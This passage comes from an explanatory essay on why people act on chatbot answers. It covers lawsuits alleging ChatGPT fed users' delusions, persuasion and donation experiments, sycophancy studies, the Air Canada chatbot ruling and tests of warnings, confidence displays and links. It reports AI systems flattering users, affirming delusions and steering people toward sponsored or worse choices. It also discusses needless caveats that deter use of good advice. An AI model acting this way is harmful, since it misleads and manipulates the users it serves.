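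Some of the lawsuits concern harm to people who had not used the chatbot. In August 2025, a former technology worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate's suit alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her for months. She had never used it and did not know what it was telling him, according to the complaint quoted by Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025). That suit has joined the coordinated cases. In April 2026, The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that a separate federal suit can go ahead despite OpenAI's attempt to stop it.

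### False reports about a former girlfriend

In another case, the alleged harm came partly from ready-to-use outputs. A woman sued OpenAI anonymously in April 2026, saying that ChatGPT had encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions about her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes her allegation that he used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports that portrayed her as abusive and dangerous, and that he sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients.

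A man set on harassing a former partner might well have done so without a chatbot. The complaint claims only that he could not otherwise have produced such long and authoritative-looking documents so quickly. If so, sending them would still count as acting on an output. Their clinical style could also have affected the recipients, since a colleague might dismiss an angry message from a former boyfriend but hesitate to dismiss what looks like a psychological assessment.

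OpenAI said it suspended the man's account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. The woman's lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and to give the woman's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The logs could help show whether the man already had the delusions when he came to ChatGPT or developed them while using it.

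## How advice from a model differs from advice from a person

People also flatter their friends, get facts wrong and talk others into bad decisions, so harm that follows a chatbot's advice doesn't show that a person would have advised better. Testing that requires giving people the same decision and having a chatbot advise some of them and a person advise the others.

Maier and colleagues compared advice from a model with advice from a person in a donation experiment with 572 participants. Of these, 423 decided how much of a £97 lottery prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won it. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision first in a text chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or to decide without a discussion. The remaining participants were the human advisers. The model and the human advisers received similar instructions, which did not ask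 them to favour the charity. The researchers truthfully told people whether they would be talking to a person or an AI.

People rated the model as more rational than the human advisers (5.82 versus 4.45 out of 7) and more trustworthy (5.64 versus 4.35). The human advisers may have been easy to beat, because they were paid participants, not experts on charity, and wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for the model.

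The better ratings did not lead to different donations. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. But the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. The published margins of error imply that each difference has a standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, of about £2.85. A study has roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference 2.8 times as large as its standard error:

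smallest difference the study would probably detect ≈ 2.8 × £2.85 ≈ £8

That is more than a quarter of the average donation. The study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of £5, and its results are compatible with the model lowering donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice.

The comparison between model and human advisers is more precise because participants with an adviser named an amount before the conversation. That first amount explains about two-thirds of the variation in final donations. Adjusting for it lowers the smallest detectable difference to £4 or £5, and the researchers still found no difference. People without an adviser made only one decision, so their donations can't be adjusted in this way.

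Maier and colleagues think donations were similar partly because the advice was similar. When they asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, compared with £35.90 for human advisers. The researchers conclude that the model's advice resembled that of human advisers because the model accommodated each user's point of view. Anyone who had tested the model only in isolation would have expected far more generous advice.

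This explanation is plausible, but the averages leave out about half of the conversations because the adviser never named an amount in them. Both sets of instructions also included an example of someone donating £47, which could have led both kinds of adviser to suggest amounts nearer the middle.

Other studies disagree about which adviser people follow more. *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (Babin and Chauhan, 2026) compared human and AI advice in economic games and found that the human advice appealed more to social norms. According to a 2024 draft of the paper, players were more generous and cooperative after human advice. But in the experiment in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students relied more on ChatGPT than on their peers when judging how much of a news article a person had written. People may reasonably expect a model to be better at recognising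 machine-written text than at deciding what is generous.

*When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, the American Marketing Association's summary of a meta-analysis, reports that people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but not when they were only evaluating it. Good ratings for an AI adviser are therefore a poor guide to whether people will follow its advice.

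### When the adviser is trying to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues got a very different result when they compared AI with professional fundraisers. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children and paid them £140 an hour. After a text conversation with a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6% of the bonus and Claude raised it by 21.3%.

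Maier and colleagues found no such gap. Sample size does not explain this, because their experiment would very probably have detected a gap of about £14, which is 14.7% of £97. A likelier reason is that Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude to raise money by explaining what a donation would achieve, whereas the advisers in Maier and colleagues' experiment had no side to argue. But the two experiments also used different charities and sums of money, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether they were talking to an AI.

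A shopping experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the instruction. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with a chatbot's help. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one. When the researchers also instructed it to persuade people to choose them, 61.2% did. The interface and models were the same, so the instruction caused the difference of about 34 percentage points. The effect might be smaller for donations, since choosing one free book over another costs no money.

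That experiment had no human advisers. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave both a chatbot and people something to promote. Participants chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees. Suppose fund A takes £2 from each payment and 5% of the final value, while fund B takes £5 and 1%. For payments of £100, the fees leave

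- fund A: (100 − 2) × 0.95 = £93.10
- fund B: (100 − 5) × 0.99 = £94.05

The market then multiplies both by the same amount, so fund B is better however the market performs. But with payments of £50, fund A is better. So there is a clear right answer, but it is hard to see without a calculation.

Compared with no advice, the chatbot raised the share of people who chose the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers, who earned a commission if the investor chose their fund, also influenced people in both directions, but by about 10 to 14 points less than a chatbot presented as the bank's. The difference was smaller for advisers who said they worked in finance, but it remained. So the instruction to persuade probably explains much of the difference between the two donation experiments, but a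 model can also be more persuasive than a person with the same aim.

One reason a model can be more persuasive than a person may be how much it can write. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political opinions, AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while elite competitive debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to similar speed and length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 compared with 37 without the limits.

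This may not explain the donations. In the petition experiments, the conversations that gave people facts about the issue changed opinions more but did not produce more signatures. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.5 wrote eight times as much as the human advisers but did not detectably change what people gave.

Secrecy could also explain part of the gap between the donation experiments. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive purpose reduced its effect by 6.8 points. But people in the fund experiment followed the chatbot just as readily when they knew a bank would profit from their choice. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments with Gemini 3 Pro cannot separate these explanations, because every version of the model had a side to argue.

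A better test would randomise both the adviser (a person or a model) and the aim (to advise or to raise money), while keeping the charity, the sum and what people know about the adviser the same. If donations varied as much as they did in Maier and colleagues' study, detecting a £4 difference between two groups would require about 560 people per group.

### One error repeated to many people

A popular model answers far more people than any human adviser could, so a single error can spread much further. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 villages have each called off a festival, and 2,000 people ask about each one, for a total of 100,000 people.

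In one version, a thousand human advisers answer 100 people each. They wrongly say yes 2% of the time, with the mistakes spread evenly across the villages. In the other, one model answers everybody. It is right about 49 villages but wrongly says yes to everyone who asks about the remaining one. In both versions, 5% of the people who get a wrong answer travel to the festival.

| | A thousand advisers | One model |
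|---|---|---|
| People who get a wrong answer | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| People who travel | 100 | 100 |
| Villages they travel to | 50 | 1 |
| Visitors to each of those villages | 2 | 100 |

A hundred misdirected visitors waste the same number of journeys whether they all go to one village or two go to each of many, but they may fill the car park if they all go to one. Repeating the same error to many people also makes it easier to exploit, since an attacker who registers one invented package name can reach everyone who gets it. But it can also make the error easier to notice and fix. Holovaty would have had little reason to build anything for Soundslice if each user had arrived expecting a different feature.

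The evidence for this difference is strongest for factual errors such as invented package names, some of which appeared in the output of several companies' models. The evidence is mixed for matters of judgement. Greubel and colleagues found that the chatbot's advice varied less than people's. But ChatGPT-5.5's suggested donations varied slightly more than those of human advisers, and GPT-4o's pension recommendations also varied from one request to the next.

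People can also repeat each other's mistakes. A thousand advisers who had all watched the same misleading video would give people the same advice, much as one model does.

### Adapting to the user's own words

There is good evidence that models adapt their advice to the user more than people do, at least towards agreement. In the donation experiment, the model affirmed what the user was doing or planning in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. This is a fairer comparison than earlier ones that took the human answers from Reddit, where people expect to argue. Open disagreement was rare from both the model (0%) and the human advisers (3%).

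Agreement may also make an adviser seem more honest. People who felt that their adviser agreed with them were less likely to think it had tried to manipulate them, and this link was about equally strong for the model and for human advisers. The experiment does not show that agreement changed what anyone gave.

A model's advice adapts to some things about a user more than others. The hospital chatbot in Sichuan gave many patients the same message about tests and medicines, whatever their symptoms. A model can therefore repeat the same factual error or general message to thousands of people while agreeing with users who hold opposite opinions. This makes its influence hard to judge from a few test questions, especially on subjects where users' preferences differ.

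### Feedback, licences and personal stakes

A plumber whose advice leads to a flooded kitchen will probably hear from the customer. A conversation with a chatbot usually ends before the user acts, and even if the user comes back to complain, the complaint does not normally change what the model tells other people. The developer would have to change the model, and may never learn of the problem.

This lack of feedback may not make a model's advice worse than a person's. Many people who give advice never learn what happened either, and feedback does not always help. Hackenburg and colleagues showed 43 of the elite debaters how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's opinion, and let them practise with the AI that had beaten them. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. But feedback on whether people were better off for following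 advice might be more useful to an adviser than this feedback on persuasion.

A model also has no professional licence to lose for bad advice. Lawyers who file invented cases risk fines and suspension, which gives them a reason to check their citations, though many have failed to. But personal stakes can make human advice worse. The human advisers in the fund experiment earned a commission for promoting a randomly assigned fund, and when that fund was the worse one, they led people to choose it.

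The company behind a chatbot usually has a stake that can influence the chatbot's advice. A bank may want its chatbot to sell expensive funds, while the developer of a health chatbot may make it cautious for fear of being sued, as Chen and colleagues suggest happened in Sichuan. The evidence therefore doesn't show that models are generally more disinterested than people or less careful than professionals. Much depends on who runs the chatbot and what they stand to gain or lose.

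### Answers that are ready to use

A friend might suggest complaining to the landlord, but a chatbot will often write the letter as well. People have submitted court filings and used unsafe code written by chatbots without checking them properly. They do the same with other people's work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer Peter LoDuca signed a document written by his colleague Steven Schwartz without properly checking it. Human professionals also write letters, contracts and programs for their clients, but they usually take longer and charge more.

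There is therefore strong evidence that models supply ready-to-use outputs and that people use them, but not that a draft makes someone more likely to act than advice alone. A direct test would compare people given a finished letter with people given the same advice without one. In the British trial, asking the chatbot for specific steps made no detectable difference, but this is only indirect evidence because a list of steps still leaves the user with most of the work.

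### Who answers for the result

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's bad advice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the reply, people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page stating that the reduction could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full fare, then applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

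The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. To win such a case, a person must show that the other side owed them a duty of care and carelessly told them something untrue or misleading. They must also show that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Moffatt therefore had to show that the chatbot's answer had affected the decision to fly. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if the full fare had been the only option. It noted that Moffatt had looked into bereavement fares beforehand and then sought the refund as the chatbot had described.

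Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. (Two slips in the decision's arithmetic seem to have made the damages 20 dollars too low.)

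The Air Canada ruling is well known but narrow. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. The airline's duty of care also came from selling Moffatt a service. That reasoning would not make Soundslice liable for what ChatGPT told users about Soundslice, and it leaves open what OpenAI owes those users.

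PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) sums up the trend as "You Own What Your Chatbot Says". By late 2026 this reasonably described where some courts were heading, but it was not yet a settled rule. In June, a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Stanciuc's *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (2026) reports that the summaries had linked two publishers to scams, though none of the cited sources made that connection. The court treated the summaries as Google's own words, not as ordinary search results. Google is contesting the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

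The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google for defamation over false statements by its AI, and Google failed to have the case dismissed in July (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). American law requires a public figure to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That standard is hard to apply to a model's output, because nobody at the company may have seen the statement before a user did. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's attempt to prove malice, which apparently relies partly on what the chatbot said about Google. The chatbot's statements would be weak evidence on their own, because models can invent explanations of their own behaviour.

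The Munich and Starbuck cases involve false claims that a model made about people, whereas Moffatt was a user who acted on a false answer. The lawsuits against OpenAI over long conversations may do more to establish what a developer owes its users.

Users can also be held responsible for what they do with an output, as were the lawyers who filed invented cases. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants could give up some of their own money to punish people who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice from an AI, advice from a person or no advice. They punished selfishness less if the advice had encouraged it, and more if the advice had urged generosity. They considered people who had followed an AI's selfish advice more responsible than those who had followed a person's, but punished both about equally.

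## What makes users more or less likely to act on an answer

People who may be punished for acting on a bad answer have a reason to check it, but many other factors influence what they do. The table sorts the main factors by the step they affect. "Random" means researchers assigned the factor by chance, and "observed" means they did not.

| Step | Factor | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
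| Belief | AI advice is available | "I don't know" answers nearly disappeared | Random |
| Belief | Feedback on earlier answers | People relied less on an assistant that was always wrong | Random |
| Belief | Knowledge of the subject | Jurilovca's mayor did not believe ChatGPT, but tourists did | Observed |
| Belief | A successful test run | Some programmers trusted insecure code because it worked | Observed |
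| Decision | Instructions to persuade | Many more people chose sponsored books | Random |
| Decision | Prior agreement | Petition signing rose mostly among strong supporters | Observed |
| Decision | Personal details | Small effect on following ordinary advice, larger when the chatbot argued for something | Random |
| Decision | Money at stake | People asked the AI slightly less often | Random |
| Decision | Court sanctions | Lawyers kept citing invented cases, perhaps at a lower rate | Observed |
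| Decision | Authority, attachment, dependence, vulnerability | More signs of distorted beliefs and regretted acts | Observed |
| Effect | A receptive doctor | Larger changes in prescriptions and tests | Observed |
| Effect | Someone registers an invented package name | The install command works and may install malware | Observed |
| Effect | Many people get the same wrong answer | A crowd in Jurilovca, a new importer at Soundslice | Observed |

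Researchers have learned much more from randomized experiments about users' beliefs and decisions than about the effects of users' actions. Even the Sichuan hospital trial, which randomly assigned access to the chatbot, did not randomize whether doctors welcomed informed patients.

An answer can influence people who never asked for it. In their last experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the AI's mostly wrong answers automatically, much as search engines display AI summaries. Participants answered "I don't know" 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI. Paying participants for right answers and charging them for wrong ones raised the rate with AI only to 7%.

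Experience with chatbots does not seem to protect people either. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who were more familiar with chatbots were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted persuasion best, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. All three findings are correlational.

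### Warnings and lessons

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people handle wrong answers and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Such warnings, like a standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, are the easiest remedy to add. In one of the studies, by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often with the standard warning as without it.

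Warnings about flattery have a similar problem. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no banner, a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI, a banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, or the same warning with a statement that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

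The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust, but did not significantly change how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. People also felt just as understood by the chatbot, which may be why its flattery still influenced them.

The paper's title slightly overstates its results. The two warnings lowered people's sense of being right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the 0.11 drop in one kind of trust. The margins of error extend to about 0.2, so the warnings may have had a small effect that the study could not confirm, but a large effect is unlikely.

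One disclaimer did better in an experiment described in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). The 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school entrance test, saw advice from GPT-4o, half of it wrong, and could then change their answers. For some participants, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their own problem. Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, this disclaimer raised the share who followed right advice from 66% to 71% and the share who rejected wrong advice from 44% to 56%. Only the combined improvement was clearly significant, and there was no such improvement when people estimated quantities. Each person saw just two questions of each kind, and the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a notice they see every day.

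Teaching people about AI beforehand has had mixed results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly gave some final-year school students a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones. The text did not significantly reduce this, and it made students ignore more of the correct ones. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* reports that when an AI that sorted images of shapes gave worse advice, telling people to be sceptical did not help them and tended to make their answers worse. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), however, reports that its lesson improved how pupils managed their use of a chatbot in a science task.

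Giving users specific information looks more promising than making them generally suspicious. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which people caught more errors after learning where a particular AI tended to fail. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues randomly assigned Australian adults to see a short animation, a set of images or neither. Both made people less inclined to ask ChatGPT about riskier health problems, without changing their willingness to ask about less risky ones. The trial measured intentions, so it is unclear whether anyone later asked a doctor instead.

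### Showing how sure the model is

A model can also indicate how likely its answer is to be right. This should help people decide which answers to check, but only if the model gives lower estimates for wrong answers than for right ones.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of showing a model's uncertainty with 192 people and eight difficult medical questions. Everyone saw the same prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong, and could click links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words the model was least sure of.

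None of these made people more accurate, and all four groups answered between 62% and 66% of the questions correctly. The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, although half of its answers were wrong. The scores for each step reduced checking. People who saw them searched the web for about 25% of the questions, compared with 34% in the group without scores, and were less likely to click links. They may have felt that the checking had already been done. They checked less even though they were also less confident in their own answers.

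The researchers wanted to test what current methods produce, so they did not select answers for which the model's uncertainty was accurate. Models often assign high confidence to wrong answers, so more accurate confidence estimates might have better effects. Wording may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

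Marking uncertainty can also make people less likely to follow good answers. In the logic experiment, highlighting uncertain words raised the share of people who rejected wrong advice from 44% to 62%. The share who followed correct advice fell from 66% to 52%, but this drop was not statistically significant. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that highlighting lowered trust in AI search results even when it also marked the parts the model was confident about.

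### Links to sources

A link lets users check an answer, but it can also reassure users who never open it. In an experiment, Li and Aral showed AI search results on subjects such as vaccines and inflation to a representative sample of 4,927 Americans. Links increased people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them. Broken or invented links increased both as much as real ones did.

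*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a better outcome. In this experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with help from an AI whose answers were sometimes wrong. When the AI gave a bare answer, adding three links had these effects:

| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| People agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| People agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 68.2% |

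The links therefore helped users with both right and wrong answers. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. Adding an explanation instead of links raised agreement with right answers to 78.2%, but it also raised agreement with wrong answers to 82.8%.

The two studies are compatible. Li and Aral measured trust and willingness to share, and some of their links led nowhere. The second study's links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so people who opened them could find the mistake. Even good links have limited effects, because participants opened them only about a quarter of the time and still accepted most of the wrong answers. The second study used questions chosen because most people get them wrong, so acceptance may be lower on easier ones.

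The name on a chatbot can also affect whether users trust its answers, much as a source does. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) compared several ways of presenting a chatbot for community health workers in India. When the chatbot appeared to come from the health department, the workers trusted 90.5% of its correct advice and followed only 9.1% of its wrong advice on fairly clear-cut questions. These percentages could be 19 of 21 answers and 1 of 11, so they may rest on very few cases. The workers also knew the subject, unlike most people who ask a chatbot about their health.

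### Making users stop and think

Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by asking them to decide for themselves first. Researchers call such features cognitive forcing functions. In older experiments, these features reduced reliance on wrong advice more dependably than explanations did, but people tended to dislike the most effective ones.

The effect depends on what people have to think about. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people use an AI for writing tasks such as analysing product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

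Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and it did not make the task more mentally demanding. Doing both that and the "what if" exercise was no better and may have been worse. Yet participants thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking users would probably pick the less effective one.

Other attempts to reduce AI's biasing effect have failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three different forcing functions did not reduce the bias, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, so this remedy may work least well for the people who most need it.

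In the experiment with logic questions, everyone had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, yet people who got ordinary advice still followed it 56% of the time when it was wrong and contradicted their answer. Another group, who saw only the AI's reasoning and had to work out its answer themselves, rejected 63% of such advice, compared with 44% for ordinary advice. When they estimated quantities, however, many ignored the AI altogether, and the share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%.

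A faulty AI can mislead even motivated users. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports three experiments with 1,372 people on reasoning puzzles. In the first, a correct AI raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and a faulty one lowered it by 15. In a later experiment, paying people for right answers and telling them how they had done improved their performance, but a faulty AI still misled them. Feedback worked better in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where one assistant was wrong every time and so was easier to learn to distrust than one that is sometimes right.

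### Turning an intention into an act

The remedies so far are meant to stop people from acting on bad advice. People also often agree with good advice but don't act on it.

Psychologists have found that people are more likely to act if they form an if-then plan, such as "if it is seven on a weekday morning, I will go for a run". *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could help people make such plans. The study randomly assigned 543 people to one of five chatbots. The simplest asked two fixed questions about the person's goal and plan. Another used a script to lead the person through the process step by step. The other three added suggestions, feedback, or both from a language model.

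Guidance and feedback led to better goals and plans, while suggestions had no detectable effect on the main outcomes. The feedback chatbot could, for example, point out that someone had left out where or when they would act. None of the chatbots made people more committed to their goals or more determined to carry out their plans. The results cover only what people wrote and intended, so they do not show whether anyone achieved their goal, such as running a marathon or learning a programming language. A better plan might still help someone whose determination is unchanged, as planning seemed to do in the petition experiment.

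A trial in Beijing measured what people did. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, recruited 233 students in university dormitories, no more than one to a room. For four weeks the students reported their electricity meter readings and shower bills. Chance then put them into three groups, which received weekly messages for five weeks:

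- a text report on their electricity and hot-water use
- the same report as an image
- the image with suggestions written by a language model, based on the student's habits and recent use

The suggestions described a specific change, such as a slightly shorter shower, and what it would save in everyday terms. Students who received them used 0.56 kilowatt-hours less electricity per room per day than those with the text report, and their saving rate was 18.3 percentage points higher. Their hot-water saving rate was 9.8 points higher, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.087). The image alone had no clear effect.

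This is some of the best evidence that text from a language model can change everyday behaviour, because the outcome came from meters and bills. Students entered the figures themselves, but a pilot study found no systematic differences between typed figures and screenshots. The researchers excluded 64 of the 233 students from the electricity results because too many of their daily records were missing or invalid. Roommates may also have contributed to the savings.

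The trial does not show that personalisation mattered, because no group received general suggestions that were the same for everyone. Any practical tip might have worked, and repetition may have helped too. Li and colleagues cite another study in which conversations with a chatbot strengthened people's intentions, but the gain had disappeared 45 days later and people did not report acting more.

The form of the conversation can also matter. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainability with a speaking avatar, type to a chatbot or have no conversation. The four avatars included a beluga whale and a likeness of Greta Thunberg. People who spoke to any of the four chose more sustainable products on a screen than people in the other two groups. The avatars' lead over the chatbot was almost the same as their lead over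 no conversation, which suggests that typing to the chatbot had little effect. Participants did not buy the products they chose, so their choices cost them nothing.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how their models should behave. Both cover the user's beliefs and choices as well as the accuracy of the answer.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to be honest about how confident it is and to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. One test is whether Claude would be comfortable telling the user how it was trying to influence them. The constitution accepts that people will rely on Claude for tasks they can't do themselves, such as writing code, if they would endorse this reliance on reflection. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude may voice concern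 but should generally respect the user's choice. The constitution also treats needless caveats and refusals over unlikely harms as failures.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness to intent, which means that a model should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI. People's instructions are usually the best guide to what they value, but the two can differ. When the lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for more cases, he wanted real ones, so a model that served his intent would have told him that it had none.

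These documents state aims but do not show how often the models meet them. The conversations in which Claude told users that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED" took place a month before Anthropic published the new constitution, so they cannot show whether it helped. Testing that would require repeating the analysis on later conversations.

### Caution and usefulness

The best argument for caution is that users often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, and that some actions are hard to undo. The man who replaced salt with bromide would have lost nothing by seeing a doctor first. A developer can also warn millions of users at once about a danger that each would otherwise have to discover alone.

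The best argument against adding warnings to answers is that most answers to ordinary questions are right, and people who ignore them lose the benefit. This harm is harder to see because nobody sues when a warning puts them off good advice. A company that responds only to complaints and lawsuits will therefore tend to be too cautious.

The logic experiment gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Highlighting uncertain words made people reject 18 more of every 100 wrong pieces of advice, but follow 14 fewer of every 100 right ones. If the harm from following a wrong answer is H and the benefit from following a right one is B, highlighting is worthwhile when

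share of wrong answers × 18 × H > share of right answers × 14 × B

If half of the answers are wrong, as in the experiment, the inequality holds even when H and B are equal. If only 5% are wrong, the left side is 0.9 × H and the right side is 13.3 × B, so the inequality holds only if a wrong answer does about 15 times as much harm as a right one does good. That could easily be true of advice on mixing medicines, but probably not of advice on a recipe. The figures are uncertain and apply only to people who at first disagreed with the AI, but the calculation shows why putting the same warning on every answer is a poor compromise. As models make fewer mistakes, a general warning leads users to reject more good advice for each error it prevents. A working link to a source can help people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones.
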